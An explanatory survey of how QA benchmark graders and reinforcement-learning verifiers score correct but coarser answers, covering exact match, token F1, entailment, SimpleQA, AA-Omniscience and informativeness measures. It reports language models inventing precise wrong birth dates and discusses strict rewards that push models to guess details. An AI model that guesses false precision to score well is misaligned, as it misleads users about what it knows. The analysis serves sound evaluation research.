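# Grading correct but less specific answers, and whether strict matching teaches false precision

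## Correct answers at different levels of detail

Many factual questions have more than one correct answer, because a true answer can be more or less detailed. For example, Mark Bils, an economist at the University of Rochester, was born on 1 December 1958, so "1 December 1958", "December 1958" and "1958" are all correct answers to "When was Mark Bils born?" Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, a study of question answering at several levels of detail, put this question to ChatGPT 3.5 in December 2023. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different replies. The replies included 22 March 1958, 19 May 1958 and 15 August 1958. All three dates are wrong, and they agree only on the year, which is correct.

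A reply of "1958" would have been true. Yet many tests of factual knowledge accept only one detailed answer to each question and give no credit for a less specific one, so "1958" would have scored no better than "22 March 1958". Such tests may understate what a model has learned. They may also distort the model itself, since developers train models on scores of this kind.

People fit the detail of an answer to what they know. Yona and colleagues point out that a parent asked for a child's date of birth gives the full date, someone asked about a celebrity may give only the year or decade, and someone asked about a stranger admits to not knowing. Listeners in turn draw conclusions from the level of detail. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher H. P. Grice, who gave the standard account of such inferences, describes two people planning a holiday in France. One asks where a friend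 lives, and the other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." Both know that this is too little to plan a visit. The listener assumes that the speaker is trying to help and concludes that the speaker does not know the town. The vague reply therefore conveys the region and, indirectly, the limit of what the speaker knows. The inference fails if the speaker is holding something back.

### What makes one answer coarser than another

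Granularity is the level of detail of an answer. A date, for example, can be given to the day, month, year or decade. One answer is coarser than another if the finer answer implies it but not vice versa. "1 December 1958" implies "1958", but "1958" could mean any of 365 days. A coarser answer is true whenever the finer one is, and it can also be true when the finer one is false, as ChatGPT's three dates show. The coarser answer is therefore always at least as probable as the finer one.

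Philosophers have studied a close relative of this relation since W. E. Johnson named it in 1921. Scarlet is a "determinate" of red because to be scarlet is to be red in a specific way, and red is likewise a determinate of colour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* lists the relation's formal properties: nothing is a determinate of itself, no two properties are determinates of each other, and the relation carries down a chain, so scarlet is also a determinate of colour. The same holds for coarser and finer answers. Some pairs of answers have no order. For example, "1 December 1958" implies both "1958" and "the winter of 1958–59", but neither of those implies the other, because the two periods only partly overlap.

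How easily one can check that a specific answer implies a broader one depends on the subject. Dates are simple because the broader answers can be derived from the written date alone. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) use a rule-based program to derive March 1879, spring 1879, 1879, the 1870s and the nineteenth century from "14 March 1879". Places require geographical facts, since "Munich" implies "Bavaria", "Germany" and "Europe" only because of where Munich is. Ellinger and Groh take these facts from Wikidata, a public database. They concede that their procedure assumes that a model which names a town also has the information that the town is in a certain region, an assumption that may be false.

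Categories form similar chains. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (Angheben, Berasi and colleagues, 2026) studies models that name what a photograph shows. If it shows a golden-winged warbler, "warbler" and "bird" are also correct. Descriptions of people form chains too, though connecting them takes some biographical knowledge. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) goes from Tony Hawk to "a skateboarder" to "a sportsman".

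Unlike a date, which always determines its month and year, a rounded number does not always determine the value at a coarser rounding. A measurement of 24.8, given to one decimal place, stands for any value from 24.75 up to 24.85. All of those values round to 25, so "24.8" implies "25 to the nearest whole number". But 24.5 stands for values from 24.45 up to 24.55, some of which round to 24 and some to 25, so it implies neither whole number.

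### What a coarser answer is not

A paraphrase, an incomplete list, a set of alternatives, a verbal hedge or an abstention is easy to mistake for a coarser answer. Requiring one-way implication rules out only some of these.

A paraphrase is as specific as the original answer because each implies the other. "The Barbican" and "Barbican Centre" name the same building, while "London" is less specific than both. A grader that accepts one of the building's names should accept the other.

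An incomplete list also passes the implication test, so implication alone is not enough to identify a less specific answer. Someone asked who wrote *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* might reply "Yona and Geva" and leave out Aharoni. The full list implies the shorter one, but not the reverse. Yet the reply identifies two authors exactly and omits the third, whereas "researchers at Google and Tel Aviv University" would describe all three less exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes a determinable from one part of a conjunction. "Red and round" implies "red", but being round is a further property, not a way of being red. The difference also matters in practice, because a reader may take a list to be complete, and on that reading "Yona and Geva" is false.

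An answer that offers alternatives can also be correct but less specific. "1958" implies "1957 or 1958", which implies neither year by itself. In an example from John Searle, quoted in the encyclopedia, yellow is more specific than "yellow or angry", but nobody would call yellow a shade of it. That example is odd because it joins unlike things, whereas "1957 or 1958" joins two neighbouring years. It also covers a narrower span than "the 1950s", so it is more informative. But it offers rival candidates, at least one of which must be wrong, while a coarser answer gives a single value at a wider level. Ellinger and Groh set conflicting alternatives aside as impossible to evaluate, though they grant that such answers can carry useful partial information. Excluding them is more a scoring convention than a fact of logic. "York or Bath" implies "England", so a grader that accepts "England" and rejects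 "York or Bath" rewards the less informative answer.

A verbal hedge changes how confident an answer sounds, but not how detailed it is. "Probably March 10, 1879" still names a day, and as Ellinger and Groh observe, "probably" does not show whether the doubt concerns the day, the month or the year. Graders may ignore the hedge altogether. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) instructs a language-model grader to treat a reply that expresses doubt and then gives an answer as committed to that answer. "In 1879, perhaps on 10 March" makes a firm claim about the year and a hedged claim about the day, so a grader has to decide which to mark.

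An abstention, such as "I don't know", rules nothing out, but it can be hard to distinguish from a very coarse answer. Under Ellinger and Groh's instructions for sorting replies, "The exact day is unknown, but she died in 1900" counts as an answer because it gives the year. If the question is where a man died, "The location is not documented. He was born in Paris" counts as no answer because it gives only his place of birth. Some replies pass the implication test but are still worthless. "Earth" is a true answer to "Where was Fiona Lewis born?", but anyone could give it without knowing who Lewis is. Yona and colleagues call an answer trivial if it can be generated from the wording of the question with the name removed.

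Archivists and librarians met most of these distinctions long before language models did. The Library of Congress' *Extended Date/Time Format (EDTF) Specification* (2019), a standard for recording dates, has a separate notation for each:

| Notation | Meaning | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | the year 1985, with no month or day | coarser date |
| 1984? | possibly 1984, but not definitely | hedge |
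| 2004-06~ | approximately June 2004 | approximation |
| [1667,1668] | one of the two years | alternatives |
| {1667,1668} | both years | list |

The standard also lets a cataloguer mark just one part of a date as uncertain, such as the year when the month is known, whereas "probably" alone doesn't show which part is in doubt.

A reply that looks like a hedge can be classified by the values that would make it true. If the correct figure is 24.8, "about 25" is a correct but coarser answer, because it is true for a range of values that includes 24.8. "Probably 25" puts forward the value 25 and expresses doubt about it, so the claim is wrong if 25 means exactly 25. In the table's notation, "about" corresponds to the tilde, and "probably" to the question mark. The range for "about 25" has no stated limits, however. Nearly everyone would include 24.8, but readers might disagree about 27. A bare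 "25" is even harder to classify, because its truth depends on whether the question invites rounding.

The question also sets the level of detail that counts as complete. "1958" is a full answer to "In what year was Mark Bils born?", even if the stored answer includes the day. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* instructs its grader to match dates at the precision the question calls for.

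### From a grade to a reward

A grader is a rule or a model that judges a response. The simplest kind is a program that ignores capitalization and punctuation and checks whether the response matches the reference answer, which is the answer stored for that question. More flexible graders are language models. They receive the question, the reference answer, the response and written instructions, and return a verdict or a probability that the response is correct.

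A grader's verdicts can be used to report a model's accuracy or to train the model through reinforcement learning. In this training, the model produces responses, each response receives a numerical reward, and the model is updated to make high-reward responses more likely. When the reward comes from checking a response against a known answer rather than from people's preferences, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and the grader a verifier. Angheben and colleagues note that the method first suited mathematics and programming, because a program can check such answers by rule. Using language models as verifiers has since extended the method to questions with freely worded answers.

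The reward is often just 1 or 0. Under strict matching, the grader gives full credit only to correct answers that are at least as specific as the reference. If the reference is "1 December 1958", then "1958", "22 March 1958" and "I don't know" all earn 0. Because the update uses only this number, it doesn't distinguish a true but less specific answer from a false one or from no answer.

### Calibration and false precision

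Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of being right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of every 100 days for which the forecast gave a 70 per cent chance of rain. A speaker may state confidence as a number or imply it by how they answer. The talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes "behavioural calibration", in which a model replies "I don't know" whenever its confidence falls below a chosen target. A model can also give a less specific answer instead of declining. It might be 95 per cent confident of a year and 5 per cent confident of a day, and be well calibrated about both. With a target of 80 per cent, it should give the year.

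False precision is detail stated beyond what the speaker's knowledge supports. Scientists avoid it in measurement by reporting only as many digits as the instrument warrants. A computer introduces it when it stores a birthday as midnight on that day, adding a time that nobody supplied. ChatGPT's three dates for Bils are falsely precise in the same sense. The replies gave the same year, but each added a day and month that conflicted with the others.

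Sometimes a model has no basis for even a less specific answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the day and month of Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. The replies did not even fall in the same season, so they supported only abstention.

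An answer can be wrong without being falsely precise. Someone who copies a full date of birth from a reliable reference work may repeat a misprint, but the evidence did support that much detail. Language models can make similar errors. Ellinger and Groh sampled 20 replies from Google's Gemma 4 31B about the birth of the chemist Harold Urey, and all 20 implied the year 1898, although he was born in 1893. If agreement between replies measures what a model's knowledge supports, the year was wrong but not too precise. Agreement is only a proxy, though, and one can fairly object that a false belief is not knowledge, however stable it is.

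A specific answer can also be correct by luck. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that a model guessing "September 10" for a birthday it hasn't learned has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Even when the guess is correct, it is falsely precise, because nothing the model had learned pointed to that day. A grader that compares the reply with the reference cannot detect this and awards full credit. Coarser answers are even easier to get right by luck. Yona and colleagues give the example of guessing "Russia" as a birthplace because a name sounds Russian. A single correct answer at any level of detail is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the fact. Repeated replies or many questions provide stronger evidence.

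One question is whether a grader should mark "1958" wrong when the reference is "1 December 1958", mark it correct, or give partial credit based on how much the year narrows the possibilities. The other is what the usual grading teaches, and in particular whether a model that gets no credit for a correct year learns to guess the day.

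## How graders treat a correct but coarser answer

The score for "1958" depends on how the grader compares a response with the reference. Some rules compare words, some compare overall meaning, and some test whether one answer follows from the other. The rules also treat answers more specific than the reference differently, such as a full date when the reference gives only the year.

### Shared words

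Exact match, a simple rule that ignores capitals and punctuation when comparing an answer with the stored one, rejects both coarser and finer answers. Yao and Barbosa (2024), in *Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment*, give the example of a question about where the television series *The Curse of Oak Island* was filmed. The only stored answer is "Oak Island", so exact match rejects the coarser "Nova Scotia, Canada" as well as a longer answer that names Oak Island and adds where it is.

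A grader can have several reference answers for one question, which may allow it to accept a coarser answer. Yona and colleagues point out a drawback of this approach, which is that "London" and "Barbican Centre" get the same credit if both are on the list. Another variant, containment, checks whether the reference appears anywhere in the response. It accepts the longer answer about Oak Island but still rejects "Nova Scotia".

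Token F1 gives partial credit by counting shared words. Precision is the share of the response's words that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the response. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). Against the reference "1 December 1958", the response "1958" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, so it scores 0.5. The response "1 December 1957" is wrong but scores higher, at 0.67, because it shares two of its three words with the reference. A correct but less specific place name can score 0, as "London" does against "Barbican Centre", because the two share no words.

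*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* measured how often such rules err. Human annotators judged 141 answers from two language models and found 115 correct. Exact match rejected 48 of those 115 and accepted none of the 26 wrong answers. Containment rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted 2 wrong ones. The correct answers that exact match rejected included paraphrases and answers to questions with faulty or incomplete references, so differences in detail can explain only some of the rejections.

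Yona and colleagues cite two studies from 2023 in which differences in granularity accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of the disagreements between lexical matching and human judges. That figure is now mainly of historical interest because it comes from the models of that time. It is also a share of disagreements, so it is not the proportion of all answers that were correct but coarser.

### Similar meaning

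Semantic similarity metrics replace word counts with a learned measure of how close two texts are in meaning. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words in context, while BLEURT is a model trained to predict human ratings. Such metrics might score a correct but coarser answer between a full match and an error.

Yona and colleagues checked this for BLEURT with answers from PaLM 2-L, a Google model. About half of the answers matched the detailed reference, with a mean BLEURT score of 0.83. Another 5.6 per cent matched only a coarser correct answer and averaged 0.28, while wrong answers averaged 0.26. A threshold high enough to reject the typical wrong answer would therefore reject the typical coarser answer too. These are averages, so some coarser answers may have scored well. But BLEURT measures how similar two answers are, which is a poor guide to whether one implies the other.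 "Paris" and "Marseille" are similar but can't both be correct, and "a skateboarder" follows from "Tony Hawk" despite looking nothing like it.

Models trained to judge whether two answers are equivalent tend to score answers too high. In a second test, on 384 human-labeled answers, *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* found that two such models, BEM and PEDANTS, assigned mean scores of 0.395 and 0.318 to wrong answers on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.010 for exact match.

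### Entailment in one direction or both

A more specific answer entails a coarser one, so an entailment test can detect coarseness directly. But a bare phrase such as "Oak Island" entails nothing, so Yao and Barbosa have the language model GPT-3.5 turn each question and answer into a full statement, then judge whether one statement entails the other.

The usual test of semantic equivalence requires entailment in both directions, so it accepts paraphrases and rejects every answer that is coarser or finer than the reference. Researchers also use this test to calculate semantic entropy, a measure of a model's uncertainty. They sample several answers to a question, group those that entail each other, and calculate how widely the answers spread over the groups. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) group 20 sampled answers per question with instructions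 that equate equivalence with "bidirectional entailment". Under this test, ChatGPT's three dates for Mark Bils would form three groups, and a fourth reply of "1958" would form another. The four replies would look like rival answers, although they all agree on the year and "1958" contradicts none of the others.

Strict matching requires only that the response entail the reference. Yao and Barbosa describe a similar 2022 proposal by Bulian and colleagues, which accepts any answer that has all the relevant content of the reference and nothing misleading. Yeh and colleagues' grader accepts a response that "matches, implies or covers the correct answer". "Implies" allows more specific answers, but "covers" is ambiguous. The year 1958 covers 1 December 1958 in the sense that the day falls within it, so a grading model could interpret the word as allowing a coarser answer.

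Strict matching can also reward false detail. If the reference is only "1958", then "22 March 1958" entails it and earns full credit even if the day and month are wrong, because the grader can't check them against the reference.

In the other direction, a grader accepts every response that the reference entails, which lets in coarser answers. Yao and Barbosa call these answers "inferior" and finer ones "superior", and count both kinds as correct. They tested the rule on EVOUNA, a collection of answers from five question-answering systems with human verdicts. On GPT-4's answers to Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the graders agreed with the human verdicts as follows:

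| Grader | Agreement with human verdicts |
|---|---|
| BERTScore | 76.0% |
| GPT-3.5, asked directly | 80.9% |
| Lexical matching | 82.5% |
| Entailment in either direction | 90.1% |
| A second human | 96.6% |

For an older system that copies its answers from retrieved passages, however, asking GPT-3.5 directly worked slightly better than entailment, at 93.6 against 92.5 per cent. Counting superior and inferior answers as correct raised measured accuracy by 10.1 per cent on Natural Questions and 6.5 per cent on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. These gains combine finer and coarser answers, so they do not show how much credit the coarser ones had been missing. The human verdicts are also flawed, because the annotators worked from the reference answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* had people check the facts for a new sample of EVOUNA answers and estimated that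 about 30 per cent of those marked incorrect were factually correct.

Accepting everything that the reference entails is too generous because it lets in incomplete lists and trivial answers such as "Earth". Yao and Barbosa therefore also tried partial marks for inferior answers. GPT-3.5 explained step by step how the response followed from the reference, and the mark depended on the number of steps or on a rating of their difficulty. The chance that an answer people accepted would outscore one they rejected was 0.91 for both versions and 0.78 for token F1. But the number of steps does not measure how specific an answer is, because "1958" and "the twentieth century" each follow from "1 December 1958" in about one step.

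### Written instructions for language-model graders

Many current benchmarks use a language model with written instructions to compare each response with the reference answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the most widely used, OpenAI's SimpleQA. Its questions are designed to have "a single, indisputable answer", and its grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

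Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) reproduce the grader's instructions in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* A response is correct if it contains the important information in the reference and contradicts none of it, incorrect if it contradicts the reference, and not attempted if it leaves out the important information but contradicts nothing in the reference.

By these definitions, "1958" should count as not attempted when the reference is "1 December 1958", but one of the worked examples suggests it could count as incorrect. In that example, which is about the names of Barack Obama's children, "Malia" alone counts as incorrect, while a response that names Malia and expresses uncertainty about the other child counts as not attempted. The difference makes some sense for lists, because "Malia" alone suggests that there is only one child. But "1958" doesn't suggest that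 Bils has no birthday. The instructions have no example of a year given in place of a full date, so the grading model has to judge which of the two Malia responses is closer.

*Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing context in a model's weights, uses a shorter version of these instructions in which the conflict is easier to see. The instructions class "incomplete" responses as incorrect and those "too vague to make a factual claim" as not attempted. But the paper describes the not-attempted class as including "insufficiently specific answers". A model that follows the instructions closely would mark "1958" incorrect, because it is incomplete but still makes a factual claim.

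How a grader treats coarser answers affects SimpleQA's main score, F1. This score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly, and is unrelated to the F1 that measures shared words. With N questions, C correct answers and U questions not attempted, it equals 2C/(2N − U). Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 50 full matches, 20 correct but coarser answers and 30 false answers. Its score is 50 per cent if the coarser answers count as incorrect, 55.6 per cent if they count as not attempted, and 70 per cent if they count as correct.

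Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, kept this score for a corrected set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. *Thomson* (August 2026), a technical report on a set of language models, still uses it. The AI research group Epoch AI uses the same grading instructions for its results page, also titled *SimpleQA Verified*, but reports only the share of questions answered correctly. Incorrect and missing responses therefore score the same, and Epoch AI tells models to give their single best guess.

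Both versions of SimpleQA grade a verbal hedge far more leniently than a missing detail. The response "most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" counts as correct. A model can therefore express doubt about its whole answer without penalty, but it loses credit if it leaves out the part it doubts. Haas and colleagues softened the rule for responses that offer several pairs of names without choosing one, which are graded "incorrect" in SimpleQA and "not attempted" in SimpleQA Verified.

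Haas and colleagues also graded each response ten times with high randomness to find those the original grader marked inconsistently. One was a response to a question about how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department. The reference answer is 7. The response said that the series gives no exact number but makes clear that he had been there for a very long time. The grader sometimes counted this as an attempt and sometimes did not. They added examples of evasive replies to the instructions so that the grader would consistently mark such replies as not attempted.

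Some graders are more lenient. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) includes a rule called "Correct Vagueness", which lets an answer pass if it is "correct but vague". Answers are scored either 0 or 1, so a vague answer that passes gets the same score as a precise one.

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* proposes FactForm, a grader with a separate label for coarser answers. Its other labels are equivalent, more specific, partial (some of several requested items) and different. Equivalent and more specific answers score 1. The grading model checks a coarser answer against a short note compiled from Wikipedia. The answer scores 1 if the note supports it, 0 if the note contradicts it, and 0.85 if the note does neither. The model's overall estimate that the answer is correct also counts for 10 per cent of the final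 score.

On the same 384 labelled answers, correct answers fell short of full marks by an average of 0.082 under FactForm and 0.198 under a yes-or-no judge that saw only the references. FactForm was also more lenient towards wrong answers, giving them 0.073 on average against 0.027. These figures cover every kind of error, so they do not isolate the treatment of coarser answers. When the same model graded the same answers twice using earlier versions of the grader, "coarser" and "partial" were among the labels least likely to recur. This is one reason FactForm scores a coarser answer close to a full match, so that a change of label makes little difference to the score.

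### Numbers and acceptable ranges

SimpleQA's instructions require a number to be correct "to the last significant figure in the gold answer" (the reference). If the reference is "120k", the last significant figure is the 2, so the response must round to 120,000. The grader accepts "115k" and "124k" and rejects "113k". A reference with more significant figures allows a narrower range. A response of "8,300" fails if the reference is 8,282, even if the questioner would have been happy with a round number. One example in the instructions breaks this rule by accepting "1.75" for a height of 1.73 metres.

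Graders treat approximations and bounds differently. When the reference is "120k", "100k" is incorrect, but "around 100k" counts as not attempted. "More than 50k" also counts as not attempted, on the grounds that it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference, even though it is a true, coarser answer that follows from the reference. Haas and colleagues kept this treatment in SimpleQA Verified.

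They did replace the rule about significant figures. Each numeric reference now comes with an acceptable range, and the grader accepts any number inside it. The width depends on the kind of quantity:

| Kind of number | Margin | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Counts up to 50 and inherently exact values | none | 89 (44%) |
| Medium-sized quantities, roughly 51 to 10,000 | about ±1% | 84 (42%) |
| Very large quantities, above roughly 10,000 | about ±5% | 12 (6%) |
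| Identifiers, codes and faulty entries | excluded | 16 (8%) |

These categories are guidelines, and some ranges depart from them. For a 105-kilometre cycle race, for instance, the grader accepts anything from 103 to 107 kilometres, almost 2 per cent either way.

The new ranges raised the F1 of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 per cent on the same 1,073 questions, or roughly 20 more correct answers. Haas and colleagues then dropped 73 questions that leading models all answered correctly, and the score fell to 55.6.

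As a side effect, a wrong but exact figure can earn full marks. Asked how many United Nations Volunteers served in 2019, a model answered 8,333. The reference is 8,282, with an acceptable range of 8,199 to 8,365, so a response that SimpleQA's grader had marked incorrect became correct. "More than 8,000" would be true, but by the "more than 50k" example it would count as not attempted. The grader accepts a range even when the question asks for an exact number. For the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, it accepts anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157.

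Some tolerance is reasonable because sources often disagree about a number, and a model shouldn't lose credit for learning its figure from a different source. Haas and colleagues kept numeric questions only if all the sources they consulted fell within 5 per cent of the original reference. The range accepts nearby values at the same level of detail, whether or not the model had any basis for the last digits, but it gives no credit for a less detailed answer.

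### A class for the wrong level of detail

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has a separate grade for accurate answers at the wrong level of detail. The benchmark, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Its grader marks each answer correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted, where a partially correct answer is "accurate and nearly complete but not at the correct level of detail". In the paper's example, the question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, and "25" is partially correct.

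The "partially correct" class also includes answers with too much detail, such as "28.1 million" when the reference for a company's profit is 28 million dollars. But under the same instructions, "100.2 million" is correct for a reference of "100 million" because it matches to the last significant figure. By that rule, "28.1 million" should also be correct.

The grader rejects some coarser answers. One question asks for a version number of the software library NumPy in the form x.y.z, and the reference answer is "1.5.0". The grader marks "1.5" incorrect, although the accompanying explanation calls it "correct but incomplete". A separate instruction requires version numbers and other identifiers to match exactly, which may explain the grade. The instructions give no example of a year in place of a full date, and it is debatable whether "1958" would count as "nearly complete".

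The benchmark's main score, the Omniscience Index, is 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a), where c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unanswered questions. A partially correct answer is worth 0, the same as an abstention. If a model gives 40 correct, 20 partially correct and 30 incorrect answers and abstains on 10 questions, its index is 10. The index would fall to −10 if the grader marked the 20 partially correct answers as incorrect, and rise to 30 if it marked them as correct.

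The benchmark's other two measures of reliability, accuracy and hallucination rate, also treat partially correct answers and abstentions alike. Accuracy is c divided by the number of questions. The hallucination rate is i/(p + i + a), the share of incorrect answers among the questions that the model didn't answer fully correctly. A coarser answer graded as partially correct therefore avoids the penalty for an error but gets no credit for being true.

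### Verifiers in reinforcement learning

Verifiers usually use even fewer grades. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 3,989 expert-level questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Each verifier returns 1 if the response is consistent with the reference and 0 if it isn't. Rule-based pattern matchers often reject correct answers in an unexpected form. Language models trained as verifiers were more accurate, reaching 96.48 per cent in chemistry, but still rejected some correct answers. General-purpose language models accepted more of the correct answers but were also more likely to accept wrong ones.

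The annotators who supplied the correct verdicts followed detailed rules for deciding when two answers are equivalent, covering notation, units and names. For example, "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" count as the same answer. The rules do not cover how to reward an answer that is true but less specific. Yao and Barbosa suggested that their partial marks could provide a softer training signal, but they tested them only for evaluation.

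### The same five responses under each rule

Suppose the question is "In what month and year was Mark Bils born?" and the reference answer is "December 1958". The table shows how each rule treats a more specific answer, a hedged match, a coarser answer, a false answer and an abstention.

| Rule | "1 December 1958" | "Probably December 1958" | "1958" | "March 1958" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
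| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token F1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Entailment both ways | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Response entails reference | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reference entails response | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Entailment either way | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified | correct | correct | not attempted or incorrect | incorrect | not attempted |
| AA-Omniscience (points) | 0 | 1 | 0 or −1 | −1 | 0 |
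| FactForm | 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

The entailment rows ignore the word "probably" and treat an abstention as no answer. The last three rows follow the graders' written instructions, but a real grading model may depart from them. FactForm's row assumes that the note doesn't settle the question and that the grading model correctly judges March to be wrong. It also leaves out the model's overall estimate. The table omits semantic similarity because its scores need a chosen threshold before they give a verdict.

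Only three rules clearly separate the true answer "1958" from both the false answer and the abstention: token F1, FactForm, and entailment from the reference to the response, whether alone or combined with the reverse test. Token F1 does this only by counting shared words, and with the fuller reference used earlier, it ranked a false date above the true year.

### When the question fixes the level

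Strict matching is easiest to defend when the question specifies the level of detail. SimpleQA Verified includes the question "On what day, month, and year was Algerian artist Mohammed Racim born?" The reference answer is 24 June 1896. A response of "1896" supplies one of the three things requested, and the omission can't be blamed on an ambiguous question. AA-Omniscience also states the required format in its questions, such as "to one decimal place".

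The same principle applies when the reference has more detail than the question requires. Haas et al. and Jackson et al. both instruct their graders to require only the information the question asks for. If a question asks in which city OpenAI has its headquarters, "San Francisco" is correct even though the reference is "San Francisco, California". If a question asks for an episode of a television series, either the episode's number or its title is enough.

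Many questions don't specify how detailed the answer should be. In the data of Yona and colleagues, "Where was Fiona Lewis born?" has at least three correct answers: Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. The original dataset stored only Westcliff-on-Sea. A grader that rejects "Essex" is enforcing a level of detail that depends on what a database happened to contain.

Even when a question states how specific the answer should be, the reference answer may not match. Haas and colleagues found SimpleQA questions that asked for a month and year, or for a full date, but had reference answers that were too specific or not specific enough. They corrected these by checking the sources. Such mismatches matter because 32.8 per cent of SimpleQA's questions require a date. If the question asks for the day but the reference answer gives only the month, strict matching accepts any day in that month.

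Even if a question explicitly asks for an artist's full date of birth, its wording doesn't determine how much an incomplete answer like "1896" is worth. The year may be enough to tell apart two artists with the same name, but someone planning an event for the artist's birthday needs the day and month.

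## Measuring how much a coarser answer says

Strict matching keeps a test from rewarding answers that are true but easy to guess. A person's name may be enough to guess "Russia" as their birthplace, but hardly the town. Language models can probably make such guesses too. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026) is based on the expectation that they have learned that the ending "-ovich" is typical of names from Russia, Ukraine, Serbia and some other countries. This doesn't work for every name, since "Lee" is common in Korea, China, Vietnam and English-speaking countries.

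Trivial answers, such as "Earth" for a birthplace or "a writer" for the author of a book, don't require a guess. When Yona and colleagues had a language model write coarser answers for their dataset, they told it to stop before reaching trivial ones. They then checked a sample of 124 questions by hand and still found uninformative answers in about 6 per cent of cases, such as "a music label" for the question of which music label represents Sarah Buxton.

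If correct but less specific answers earned full credit, a model could score well without knowing anything more. Ellinger and Groh took the birth and death dates that a small model, LFM2.5-1.2B, gave for famous people and reduced each date to its century. Accuracy rose from 14 to 87 per cent. They also wrote fixed replies, such as "written by an author" for any question about who wrote a book, and compared them with the answers of four models. A true answer beat a false answer or an abstention, and if both answers were true, the more detailed one won. The fixed replies won between 75 and 93 per cent of the comparisons.

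A strict grader gives no credit to any of these answers, but it also gives none to "1958". To credit "1958" without also crediting "Earth", a grader needs a measure of informativeness, meaning how much a correct answer narrows the possibilities. Researchers have proposed at least four such measures.

### Position in a list of answers

Yona and colleagues' scheme, GRANOLA (short for "granularity of labels"), stores several correct answers to each question, ordered from finest to coarsest. The grader looks for the finest stored answer that matches the response. If that is answer number i, the informativeness of the response is

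exp(−λ(i − 1)).

An error or an abstention scores 0. The evaluator chooses λ, which sets how quickly credit falls. With λ = 0.7, the first three answers on a list are worth 1, 0.50 and 0.25. With λ close to 0, they are all worth nearly 1.

The scheme needs only an ordered list, so it works for people, books and record labels as well as for dates and places. But an answer's position in the list is a poor guide to how informative it is. For the question "Where did Marcel Gaumont die?", the stored answers are Paris, Île-de-France and France. The database entry described Paris only as the capital of France, and the language model that wrote the list added the region itself. That moved "France" from second place to third and, with λ = 0.7, lowered its value from 0.50 to 0.25, although "France" is equally informative in either position.

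Such differences are common, because about 20 per cent of the questions have two stored answers, 60 per cent have three and 15 per cent have four or more. Ellinger and colleagues used the same dataset to build Granuscore and put all the lists on a common scale from 1 (finest) to 4 (coarsest). "England" appears 487 times, at all four levels.

The formula also treats every step down a list as the same loss. "Essex" is the second answer for Fiona Lewis's birthplace, and "an economist" is the second answer to "Who is August von Hayek's child?", after Friedrich Hayek. Both earn the same credit, though a county is surely more informative about a birthplace than a profession is about who someone is. Sometimes the order is wrong. The list for the owner of Eccles Coliseum puts "a public university" ahead of "a public university in Utah", so the more informative answer earns less. Yona and colleagues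 found ordering errors in 9 per cent of the sample they checked by hand.

Researchers who sort documents into categories have had the same problem. *Revisiting Hierarchical Text Classification* (2024) criticises a standard score for assuming that a category's depth in the hierarchy shows how specific it is. It describes Valmadre's 2022 alternative, which takes the base-2 logarithm of the total number of labels and subtracts the base-2 logarithm of the number still possible. If there are 1,024 labels and a category contains 32 of them, naming the category supplies 10 − 5 = 5 bits of information, whatever its depth. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (2024) also measures the information in a label. The label at the top of its hierarchy covers everything, so it is worth 0, which is the right value for "Earth".

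### The uncertainty an answer removes

Ellinger and Groh apply this idea to dates and places. Let A be the range of possibilities before the answer, B the range that the answer leaves open, and F the range that the finest answer would leave open. The normalized information gain is

G = log(A/B) / log(A/F).

It is 0 for an answer that rules nothing out and 1 for an answer at the finest level. The base of the logarithm doesn't matter because it cancels.

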